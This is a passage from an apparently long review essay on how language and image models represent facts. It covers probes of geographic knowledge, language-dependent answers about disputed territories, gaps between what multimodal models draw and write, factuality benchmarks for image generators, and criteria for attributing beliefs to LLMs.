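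Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 always made the probes less accurate. The 4-bit versions of models with 70 billion weights or more did no better than 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion. Instruction training made coordinates harder to read from Llama models but made little difference in most Mistral and Qwen models. In written answers, larger models mostly did better without instruction training, but models below 7 billion weights needed it to give usable coordinates. A model with a lower probe score after instruction training may still hold the geography in a form that a linear probe can't read.

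Some models also made errors in writing negative longitudes. Mistral-7B-Instruct left out the minus sign for towns west of Greenwich, which reflected Brittany across the prime meridian. This error would move Brest, at 4.5° W, about 660 kilometres east into Champagne. On a map of the answers, it would look like a large gap in the model's knowledge of France, although the number of degrees was correct.

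Decoupes and Guille also got much better results from their probes when the prompt asked where the town was than when it contained only the name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found almost no difference. The results may differ because Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer and Gurnee and Tegmark an earlier one. Similarly, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* that, in some models that accept images, information about where a photograph was taken faded in the later layers unless the prompt asked for coordinates. A model may compute the location in its earlier layers and keep it through the last layer only when it is relevant to the answer.

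### Whether models use these maps

The probes predict coordinates from a place's name, while in the land-or-water test the model is given coordinates and has to classify them as land or water. Models often learn a fact in only one direction, so a good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on the other.

A probe can also succeed by using information that the model does not use in its answers. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's analogy of a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour. The colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but the brain would make no use of the match. Williams raises a more plausible possibility for text models, that the arrangement of place names inside a model may reflect which names occur together in text, and look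 like a map only because people write about neighbouring places together.

Part of the information a probe finds may already be in the prompt. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which examines geometric drawings, lists this as one reason why an accurate probe doesn't show what a model learned in pre-training. The same problem applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's world set, where about a quarter of the names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

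Researchers can test whether a model uses its map by changing the map and checking whether the answers change. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this with two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, in *More than Correlation*. Altering the internal states that represented location affected both the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a task that needs geography. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, report similar evidence for the positions of objects in described scenes. These results show that some models use spatial information for some tasks, but a chatbot could still name the capital of Poland from a direct link between "Poland" and "Warsaw", without using coordinates.

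### Who owns a disputed territory

Models can also disagree with themselves about whose land a place is. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models which claimant each one belonged to. Their benchmark, BorderLines, puts every question in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 in all. For territories with a known controller, they measured the effect of language as

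$$\Delta = \frac{C - N}{N}$$

where $C$ is how often the model names the country in control when asked in that country's language, and $N$ is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. For GPT-4, $C$ was 76.9% and $N$ was 63.2%, a relative gap of about 22%. Having the model begin its answer "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the gap to 10%, and having it answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using raised the gap to 34%.

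GPT-4 said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. When the prompt opened by casting it as a peacekeeper, it named Ukraine in both languages. For the Golan Heights, the same opening made the answers differ between languages. GPT-4 had named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it named Syria in Arabic.

The language of the prompt still affected the answers of several newer models. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 political questions. Changing the language altered the models' positions more than adding arguments or reversing the question did, and they tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. In English, eight of the nine assigned Crimea to Ukraine. Answers about Kashmir were much less stable.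 Eight models took the opposite side for at least one of three English wordings, so a different answer in Hindi or Urdu would be weak evidence that language affected it.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, gave 17 models ten prompts about Taiwan in English and Chinese. Answers passed only if they acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the scores measure agreement with Taiwan's position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every prompt in both languages. Ko counts the other 15 models as biased by language, but Llama 3.3 70B passed the same nine prompts in both languages and Qwen3 Max passed none in either, so the results of at most 13 models changed with the language.

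DeepSeek Chat passed five prompts in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko suspects was a deliberate effort to influence foreigners. A simpler explanation may be that the Chinese prompts, written in the traditional characters standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, led the model to draw on Taiwanese text. In the BorderLines study, GPT-4 in its peacekeeper and citizen roles assigned Taiwan to the Republic of China when prompted in traditional characters and to the People's Republic when prompted in simplified ones.

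Training text probably accounts for much of the effect. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements in many languages. Countries whose languages drew more pro-Russian answers tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of about 0.58) and to give Ukraine less aid (about −0.7). In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection used for training, 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and only 1.0% of the Russian. Adding a country's state media articles to the prompt moved the answers of four older models towards that country's claims, but this test did not measure how much such articles affect answers through training.

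### What the model's view means across languages

GPT-4 named a different owner of Crimea in Russian than in Ukrainian, but the two answers differ less than they seem to. Both included facts about the dispute. The Russian answer added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and the Ukrainian answer added that the annexation was illegal. The prompt required a single country, although "belongs to" can refer to control or to legal title.

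More specific questions could show whether the facts a model gives also change with the language. For example, it could be asked who has administered Crimea since 2014 and whose territory the UN General Assembly considers it to be, which both have definite answers. If the model gives the same answers in Russian and Ukrainian but still names different owners, its knowledge is stable and the language affects only which owner it names. If those answers change too, the model recalls different facts in different languages, as it sometimes does on undisputed subjects.

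When a model's answers differ only in their verdict, they don't show which verdict is its real view. GPT-4 answers that Crimea is Russian when asked in Russian with a particular prompt, but not when asked in Ukrainian. Asking in English isn't a neutral way to settle the matter either. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) asked GPT-4o about the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. The model named China when asked in Chinese, but Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines have claims of their own. After the researchers added English documents, most of them neutral, to the prompt, the Chinese answers also changed to Vietnam.

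## The same fact drawn and written by one system

A model's answer can depend on the language of the question and on whether the user asks for a sentence or a picture. GPT-5 typed the names of the American states correctly but garbled them on a map. For some kinds of knowledge, though, a system gets a fact right in a picture but wrong in text, so text is not always the better test of what it knows.

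### Film posters from memory

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-5 draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe them in text. They told it to make the descriptions accurate and mention nothing that wasn't there, and they checked that it hadn't searched the web. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, and the descriptions failed 45%. The researchers named this effect modal aphasia, after the inability to produce or understand language.

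A second model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote the requirements. It compared the original poster with the picture, and separately with the description, and noted which details were right, wrong, missing or invented. It then merged its notes into one list of requirements for each poster, adding a requirement that anything invented in either version be absent, and graded both versions against that list. Aerni and colleagues repeated the process three times and corrected the results by hand.

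The list for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* has 17 requirements. Thirteen are things that belong on the poster, such as Dobby's face in the lower left corner and the sword in Harry's hand, and four are characters who must not appear. ChatGPT-5's picture met 16 of the 17, and its written description met 10. Among other errors, the description gave Harry a wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix.

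Requirements of the second kind are unfair to the descriptions. Each one exists only because either the picture or the description invented something. The pictures invented nothing, so the descriptions were almost certain to fail these requirements. The counts from one round of grading show how much this affects the results.

| Requirements, all nine posters | Failed by the pictures | Failed by the descriptions |
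|---|---|---|
| Details that belong on the poster | 6 of 122 | 43 of 122 |
| Things that must be absent | 0 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

Without the second row, the failure rates are 5% and 35%, so the gap remains. A description can also fail by leaving a detail out, which is a lesser fault than getting it wrong. But in 24 of the 43 failures in the first row, the description included the detail but got it wrong, compared with three for the pictures.

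The experiment shows that a system can contain a great deal of information that its text answers get wrong. A likely reason is that web pages often show a film's title next to its poster but seldom describe where everything on the poster is. The experiment doesn't show how often a system's drawings are more accurate than its written answers, because Aerni and colleagues chose detailed posters that the model had memorised well, and when ChatGPT-5 offered several pictures they kept the most accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok couldn't reproduce any of the posters.

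Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise the poster before describing it didn't close the gap, although the model couldn't draw as part of its thinking.

### Invented faces

OpenAI hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes pictures. If it hands requests to a separate image generator, the posters could be stored in that generator, and there would be no reason to expect the text model to describe them. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version of the experiment with two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon.

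The researchers generated 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five choices of accessory. They gave each portrait a random name, such as Halsey Welson, and trained the models to draw the right portrait from the name alone. This training changed only the language part of each model, not the parts that convert pictures into internal states and back.

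Afterwards, the models drew faces whose attributes largely matched the originals. They barely beat chance (about 20%) on multiple-choice questions that gave only the name and asked about the same attributes. Their text answers were right about a third as often as their pictures.

A separate visual memory can't explain this, because the only weights that changed were in the language part. Nor can a lack of vocabulary, since the answer options supplied the words. In a second experiment, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and could then draw combinations they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than guessing when asked in text which position each word meant.

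The result is firmer for Janus-Pro than for Harmon, which often gave malformed answers that the researchers had to discard. The result also doesn't settle what the models had learned. Their training always went from a name to a picture, much as models in the reversal experiments learned facts in only one direction. The weights might enable a model to paint Halsey Welson's eyes green but contain nothing that could lead it to the word "green". Or they might hold a usable fact that the models had never learned to put into words.

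### Whether learning to draw helps a model answer

One way to decide between these is to teach a model to answer questions about some of the things it has drawn, and then ask about the rest. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, did this with three unified models. They invented 350 facts of seven kinds, including the shape of a badge, the number on a player's jersey and the title of a book. Each fact appeared in about 25 training pictures, but never in the captions. A caption might mention Arvenbrock's jersey, but only the picture would show the number 10.

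The table gives the percentage of correct results. The last three columns cover only facts that the models had not been trained to answer questions about.

| Model | Pictures | Text answers | After practice in answering about other things | After practice in drawing, then answering | Drawing first in the test too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| GLM-Omni | 54 | 15 | 13 | 27 | 41 |
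| SenseNova-U1 | 61 | 20 | 28 | 29 | 35 |

Guessing would get 16% of the text answers right. Li, Hong and colleagues describe the first result as direct but incomplete transfer from drawing to language, but this overstates it, because two of the three models did no better than guessing. SenseNova-U1 did slightly better than guessing, mostly because of a single category, in which it correctly named the larger of two invented countries 34 times out of 50, when guessing would give 25. With three models and seven categories, one score like that could be luck.

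The later columns are better evidence. After SenseNova-U1 was trained to answer questions about half of the badges, it named the right shape for 68% of the other half, and for 84% when the training examples also included drawing. Guessing would give 20%. The shapes of those other badges had appeared only in pictures, so the model must have learned them by drawing. So its earlier failure to name badge shapes in text was largely a failure to recall what it had learned.

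The results for jersey numbers were different. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number 88% of the time but got 0% right in text, and all three models still scored 0% in text after practice with other players. When the models drew the jersey before answering, they got 4%, 36% and 20% right. Drawing can evidently help a model recall a fact, as written thinking does, though these models had trained on examples of drawing before answering.

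*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, examined the same question on a larger scale. Adding more drawing to a model's training made little difference to its answers about pictures. In a controlled test with simple scenes, the researchers removed a colour or shape from all the training questions and descriptions but left it in the pictures that the model learned to draw. The model then answered questions about that colour or shape no better than a model trained entirely without it. But when given extra training on such questions, it learned faster than the other model, and its accuracy during that training averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

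*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that drawing and answering help each other when both rely on the same knowledge or skill, with examples from geometry and spatial reasoning. But when a model learns to draw isolated facts like jersey numbers, it seems to store information in its weights that it can use in text answers only after further training, and sometimes not even then.

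### Right in words, wrong in the picture

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a system can answer in words or with an image. For instance, it might be asked to name the person who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or to produce a picture of him. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of 200.

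On questions about world knowledge, text usually did better. The published scores imply these percentages of questions:

| System | Both right | Only the text right | Only the picture right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 52 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 59 | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 67 | 29 | 1 | 3 |

The last row may not describe one system, because a caption in the paper attributes the GPT text answers to GPT-5-mini. BAGEL is more clearly a single system. Oddly, UniWorld-V1, a small open model, got about 93% right in both pictures and text, and its picture score was far above GPT-Image-1's. In GIR-Bench, another comparison of the two abilities, UniWorld-V1's pictures of real things resembled the originals much less than GPT-Image-1's did.

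Whether the drawing or the text is more accurate also depends on the task. On questions about changing a picture, BAGEL drew the change correctly 76% of the time and described it correctly 59% of the time.

Wang and colleagues summarise each system with a gap score from 0 to 100, which is harder to interpret than the raw percentages. They estimate a text ability and an image ability for each system and turn the difference into a number $G$ between 0 and 1. They then adjust it according to $f$, the share of questions the system fails in both forms, and $s$, the share it gets right in both:

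$$\log\frac{G'}{1-G'} = \log\frac{G}{1-G} + 2(f - s)$$

A high gap score can mean that a system does badly in both forms. Two systems with the same difference in ability, $G = 0.5$, can have very different scores. A system that fails 90% of the questions in both forms and never gets both right scores 86, while one that fails 10% in both forms and gets 80% right in both scores 20. On the counting questions, EMU3.5 got 3% right in text and none in pictures, and its gap score was 93.

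Even the raw percentages don't compare quite the same knowledge. Naming Gabriel García Márquez takes three words, while drawing a recognisable portrait also requires knowing what he looked like. In GIR-Bench, Li and colleagues controlled for this by asking for pictures of 300 animals, plants and places, either by name or through an indirect description. Qwen-Image drew New York's *Charging Bull* well when the prompt named it, but not when the prompt described a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989. Every system in the comparison did worse with descriptions, so not knowing what things look like can't explain all the failures.

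Besides the narrow connection between the language part and the drawing part, Li and colleagues suggest two other causes. The language part may work out what the description refers to without the drawing part using the result. The training data also mostly pairs finished captions with finished pictures, so it has few examples that go from a riddle to its solution and then to a picture.

Their evidence that the models had solved the riddles is weak, though. The open unified models in their test recognised 87% to 97% of the things in photographs, but a model can recognise *Charging Bull* in a photograph without knowing who made it. Asking the models in text what each description refers to would be a better check. BAGEL's reasoning provides that check in one case, since BAGEL wrote "I Have a Dream" correctly and then failed to draw the phrase.

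In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the language parts of three unified models to alter facts, for example making apples blue, and then asked for pictures without mentioning the altered detail. With the best combination of model and editing method, the new fact appeared in the text for 76% of the edits and in the pictures for 18.5%.

Much of that gap exists because the edits were shallow even in text. The 76% figure covers only the exact sentence each edit targeted, and counts only the first token of the answer. For edits to properties such as colour, success in text fell by about 70% when the prompt put the object in a realistic setting.

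Gao and colleagues also had the models write down the relevant facts before drawing. With one editing method, this raised Ovis-U1's share of correct pictures from 10% to 28%. Ovis-U1 had stated the new fact in 54% of cases, so in at least a quarter of all cases it wrote the fact down but drew the picture wrong. Some of those failures must come from the drawing part or its connection to the rest of the model, because the text it received already contained the fact.

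### Depicting a claim and asserting it

These experiments treat a picture as an answer to a question, but most pictures are made on request. Someone who asks for a map with Sydney marked as Australia's capital will probably get one, and the map will show only that the system can follow the request. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *False Claims, Credible Images* that commercial image systems often illustrate claims that they identify as false when asked.

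Text can present something as true, though it can also be fiction or a press statement written to order. It can also express uncertainty, with a "perhaps" or an "I don't know". A picture has to fill in details whether or not the system has any information about them. A portrait of Halsey Welson with open eyes needs some eye colour, and a map that marks a capital has to put it somewhere. A wrong detail in a picture may therefore be filler that the system would never have given as an answer.

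People can turn a picture into an assertion by how they use it. When officials showed the State Department's map of Africa at a conference, the map became a claim about where Nigeria is, regardless of how the system that drew it would have answered a question about Nigeria's location.

A picture is good evidence of stored knowledge only when the prompt leaves the fact open, as the request for Arvenbrock's jersey did.

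### Failure in one medium

Failure in one medium doesn't show that a system lacks a fact. On GapEval's questions about world knowledge, BAGEL failed 42% when it answered in pictures and 12% when it answered in text, but only 6% in both. On the jersey numbers, a text-only test would instead underestimate SenseNova-U1, because the model couldn't state in text any of the numbers that it could draw.

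Counting a fact as known if the system either draws or writes it correctly gives the system two chances to guess, which matters most when there are few possible answers. Drawing and writing also reveal different things. A correct picture of a poster shows that the system has stored the poster's appearance, but not that it can answer a question about who is on it.

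## How accurately image generators depict facts

An evaluator must decide which details of a picture are facts before marking it right or wrong. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as a detail that someone can verify objectively from the picture, using reliable sources where necessary. An ethanol molecule has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a particular arrangement, so a picture with three carbon atoms is wrong. Chemists usually colour oxygen red, but this is only a convention, so blue oxygen is not an error.

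The facts an image must get right also depend on the prompt. A picture of "three dogs" can show dogs of any breed, but a picture of "three French bulldogs" must show the features of that breed. The Statue of Liberty is green today, but its copper was still brown in 1890, so a picture of the statue in that year should show it brown.

### Building a list of facts

FAGER is also the name of the procedure that Lim and colleagues use to write and apply a list of facts for any prompt. For "the Statue of Liberty in 1890", it works like this:

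1. A text model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposes facts at three levels of detail. The first level is that the statue is there at all. The second includes its copper colour and the torch in its raised right hand. The third includes the seven spikes on the crown and the date on the tablet.
2. A model that accepts images, Qwen3-VL-8B, lists what it can see in a reference picture.
3. GPT-5.4-mini merges the two lists and removes conventions and incidental details. The prompt takes priority over the reference picture, which matters here because a modern photograph would show a green statue.
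4. GPT-5.4-mini turns each fact into a question whose correct answer is yes, and Qwen3-VL-8B answers the questions by looking at the generated picture.

A "yes" earns 1 point, "unknown" 0.5 and "no" 0, and the score is the average. If a generator wrongly draws a statue green and makes its tablet unreadable, but gets the other eight of ten details right, it scores 0.85, even though the colour is the only detail that depends on the date.

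To test FAGER, Lim and colleagues paired real pictures with generated ones and checked whether the real picture scored at least as high. It did in 73% of pairs about science and 97% of pairs about culturally specific objects, compared with 37–53% under an older method based on a single question about the whole prompt. The test is lenient because ties count as correct, so a method that gave every picture the same score would pass every time. In a small comparison with human raters, FAGER's results matched their judgments on 17 of 20 pairs.

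On five sets of prompts, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 82 to 91 out of 100, and FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from 2024, scored 60 to 75.

### A broad test of ten generators

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad test. Its main part has 1,622 prompts, of which 52% are about natural science, 30% about society and culture, and 18% about mathematics and other formal subjects. Another 550 prompts are more open-ended. In one of these, the model must draw an adult and a child pushing a door from opposite sides so that it stays still, with the adult near the hinge.

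Every prompt has its own checklist. For a torii gate at the entrance of a Japanese shrine, the picture must show a gate with two pillars and a crossbar, the gate must look like a torii and not, say, a Chinese archway, and the surroundings must suit a shrine. In the main part, a picture is correct only if it passes every required check:

$$S = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the picture passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails. This is strict. In a sample of 50 pictures with about six checks each, human annotators passed 78% of the checks. If failures were independent, only about 23% of pictures would pass all six.

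Human annotators also graded 480 pictures, about 80 from each of six generators. The agreement figures that Yu and colleagues published imply that 183 of these pictures, or 38%, were fully correct.

The ranking of ten generators is based on pictures from April 2026, graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first, followed by Seedream 5.0 Lite and Recraft V4. Midjourney V7 came last, although its pictures were visually appealing. Nano Banana 2 had web and image search switched on, however, so its lead may not come from knowledge in its weights. Qwen-Image 2.0 received its prompts through a chatbot, which could have added facts to them. The ranking includes none of OpenAI's generators.

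The generators passed more of the checks for the right objects than of the checks for relations, labels, formulas and arrows. For instance, a picture might show a recognisable convex lens but with light rays bending the wrong way.

### Missing knowledge or failed drawing

To find out how many failures came from missing facts, Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 prompts to state the facts as direct drawing instructions. The share of correct pictures rose from 27% to 41%. For prompts that had only hinted at the fact, the share doubled from 33% to 67%, but the published percentages are consistent with a sample of just three such prompts, with one correct picture before the rewriting and two after.

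The percentages are consistent with a rise from 65 correct pictures to 98, so stating the facts removed a net 33 of the 175 failures, about a fifth, and left 142. Some of those 33 may not have been failures of knowledge, because a direct instruction can be easier to follow. For this reason, Yu and colleagues say the test can't cleanly separate a model's knowledge from its ability to draw.

Yu and colleagues also compared the generators on ordinary prompts that need little knowledge. Kling Image 3.0 Omni, from the company whose researchers built KnowVis, did about as well as its rivals on those prompts but came ninth on KnowVis. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weaker knowledge. But the KnowVis prompts also require more labels and diagrams, so the model's difficulty could partly be in drawing them.

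The 142 remaining failures may not all be drawing failures either, because a written instruction can name an unusual animal's features without conveying exactly what the animal looks like. A better test would supply pictures as well as words.

### Systems that search before drawing

*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ORIG, a system that looks up facts before generating an image. To depict Tesla's Optimus robot shaking hands with the Unitree G1, for example, the system needs each robot's height and appearance. A text model breaks the prompt into questions, searches the web for text and images, discards irrelevant results and decides whether to search again. It then writes a longer prompt and passes it to the image generator with reference pictures.

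The test had 514 prompts and 4,093 true-or-false questions about the resulting pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct details, with GPT-5 as the text model.

| What the generator received | GPT-Image-1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 32.1 | 34.6 | 19.0 |
| Details that GPT-5 added without searching | 40.4 | 41.4 | 31.5 |
| Details and pictures that ORIG found | 50.1 | 51.4 | 39.7 |
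| Correct details and pictures chosen by people | 80.8 | 81.8 | 74.5 |

The first row is low partly because Tian and colleagues deliberately removed prompts that models could already draw correctly without searching. The second row shows that GPT-5 could supply facts that the generators hadn't drawn from the prompt alone. When an older text model, Qwen2.5-VL, added the details instead, GPT-Image-1 scored only 32.5%, almost the same as with no help. A picture's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which text model wrote the final prompt.

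In the last row, the generators had the right information but still got 18–26% of the details wrong. They presumably made most of those errors while drawing, though some may be grading mistakes. Better searching could still help a great deal, since ORIG found only about three quarters of the facts it needed.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, trained a small model to search for information for an image generator, whose weights they left unchanged. They rewarded the small model both for collecting enough correct information and for the quality of the final picture. On 630 prompts, Qwen-Image's score rose from 15.0 to 31.5 out of 100, and Seedream 4.5's from 31.0 to 47.3. The score of Nano Banana Pro, which could already search for text, rose only from 50.4 to 53.3, and the improvement came from visual details, where reference pictures help.

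A fifth of the weight in these scores goes to the general scene and visual appeal, so they don't measure accuracy alone. About 12 of Qwen-Image's original 15 points came from those two criteria. Its score for correct visual details rose from about 7 to 26, a much larger relative gain than its overall score showed. Feng and colleagues also saw Qwen-Image make mistakes in scenes with several characters after the search had found the right information.

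A correct picture from an image generator that can search is weak evidence of its parametric knowledge, as is a written answer that draws on a search. If the generator draws Optimus accurately, it may have taken the robot's proportions from a photograph it had just found. The scores from the prompt alone are better evidence of what the weights contain, provided that no chat model has added facts to the prompt.

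### What generators add to an open prompt

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) studied how image generators fill in what a prompt leaves open. They prompted three open generators to depict a person doing each of 100 everyday activities in ten periods, without mentioning a style, and collected 30,000 pictures. The table gives the most common style for three of the periods.

| Period | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
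|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% |
| 1910s | Black and white, 75% | Black and white, 82% | Black and white, 73% |
| 1990s | Colour photograph, 95% | Colour photograph, 96% | Illustration, 50% |

An engraving can show 17th-century life accurately, so these defaults aren't errors of fact. They probably reflect the kinds of pictures that survive from each period and appear in training data. They can be hard to change. Even when the prompt asked for photorealism, Stable Diffusion XL produced engravings for 83% of the 17th-century scenes.

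Generated images have also included headphones in an 18th-century scene and a laptop in the 1930s. These are errors of fact, but they don't show that the system would date headphones to the 18th century if asked. The association between music and headphones may have outweighed the date.

Image generators also have default ways of depicting countries. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists excessive flags and favela backgrounds among the most exaggerated features in pictures of Brazilians eating or celebrating, and oversized bead necklaces among those in pictures of Nigerian celebrations. *GeoDiv* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew stoves with ovens for the United States but left the ovens out for most other countries.

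A picture of a Brazilian meal with a favela in the background isn't necessarily wrong, because some Brazilians do eat in favelas. But if 90 out of 100 such pictures had that background, the set would misrepresent the country. Testing for this kind of error requires many pictures and real statistics to compare them with.

An image generator may have learned more about a country than its default images show. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that open generators could draw many places distinctly when the prompt named them, but produced a narrow stereotype when the prompt named only the country. Asking for specific cities or regions is therefore a better test of what a generator has learned.

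In commercial systems, the stereotype may enter when a text model rewrites the prompt, before the image is generated. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday subjects, such as a living room, and then named a place, usually in a local language, for 31 combinations of place and language. After rewriting, prompts that named the United States were the most similar to those that named no country. For non-Western countries, the rewriting added the same narrow set of stereotyped words to prompts about unrelated subjects.

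Urman and colleagues tested whether those words changed the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. This test covered only prompts in English about the United States, Britain, Australia and India. They found that the rewriting itself caused some of the stereotyping. A stereotyped picture from GPT-Image-1.5 may therefore reflect the small text model that rewrote the prompt more than the image generator. But rewriting can't explain every default, because the open generators in the historical study drew directly from neutral prompts.

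### When another model grades the pictures

All of these tests rely at least partly on other models to grade or describe the pictures. KnowVis allows the closest check on how well that works, because people also graded 480 of the pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded. Gemini passed 214 of them, including 44 that the annotators failed, and failed 13 that the annotators passed. It graded 45% of the pictures as correct, compared with 38% for the annotators.

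Gemini agreed with the annotators on 88% of pictures, but that may overstate how well it would do on new ones, because Yu and colleagues had used half of the prompts to refine its instructions. When they ran it again with the same settings, agreement fell to 84%. In one case, Gemini wrongly passed a picture of a bride who was supposed to have her back to a group of women. Her back was to the viewer instead, and the women were in front of her.

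In both FAGER and Tian and colleagues' test, the right answer is always yes or true, so a grading model that tends to agree will raise every score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models grading written answers about pictures often ignored the picture and preferred whichever answer looked more informative. If they treat generated diagrams the same way, a diagram full of wrong labels could score higher than a plain but correct one.

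A grading model may also lack the relevant fact. In Tian and colleagues' test, people wrote the questions and chose the references, which reduces this risk. Feng and colleagues used reference pictures generated by Nano Banana Pro, which was also one of the generators being tested. People checked the samples, but any error they missed could count against a generator that had depicted the detail correctly.

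Rankings are more reliable than grades for single pictures. When Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 did the grading instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same three generators topped the KnowVis ranking, and no generator moved more than two places. GPT-5.5's agreement makes it unlikely that Nano Banana 2 came first only because another Google model graded it. Human graders aren't fully consistent either. Five annotators answered the same 288 checks and all agreed on 83% of them.

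## When an answer can be treated as a belief

Graders can tell whether a model's text or image answer is right, but people often go further and say that the model believes it. Attributing a belief to the model describes more than its response to one prompt, because it also predicts how the model will respond to others. If a chatbot believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, it should name Canberra however the question is worded, and it should object to an itinerary that sends a visitor to Sydney to see the national parliament. One contrary output needn't count against the belief if the prompt explains it, for example by asking for a false press statement.

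Goldstein and Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains belief in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. They find strong evidence that text models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that the models' outputs are stable enough to count as actions in pursuit of goals.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a text model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict the next token. They say that sceptics who rule this out confuse what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things. Keeping track of which statements are true could similarly help a model predict text. The argument doesn't establish that any model actually has beliefs.

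### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar for a correct forecast, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and propose four criteria that it can meet to varying degrees.

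**Accuracy** means that the representation matches the truth on questions the model ought to get right, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. A probe can appear to meet this standard while tracking something other than truth. Some early truth probes did this and failed on negated statements. On one set of common facts, the accuracy of one such probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Adding negations to the data is easy, but other properties, such as being easy to verify online, are harder to separate from truth.

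**Coherence** means that the representation respects logic and probability. If it marks "Brest is west of Paris" as true, it should also mark "Paris is east of Brest" as true and "Brest is east of Paris" as false. OLMo2-1B's outputs were incoherent about dates, because the year it stated often disagreed with the year its verb tenses implied. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so it is more useful to measure how far they fall short. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities estimated with probes were rarely exactly coherent, but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

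**Uniformity** means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects. A probe fitted to sentences about the locations of cities should also work on sentences about the dates of battles. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different "truth" directions even for positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion is partly a matter of convenience. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still track it, but researchers couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject.

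**Use** means that the model draws on the representation when it produces an answer. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether "Paris is in France" was true or false, then altering the internal states that seemed to encode the sentence's truth. If the model still answers "true" after the change, the representation fails the test. Passing is only partial evidence of use, because a belief that Paris is in France should also affect the model's advice about which currency to take there. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a comprehensive test of use.

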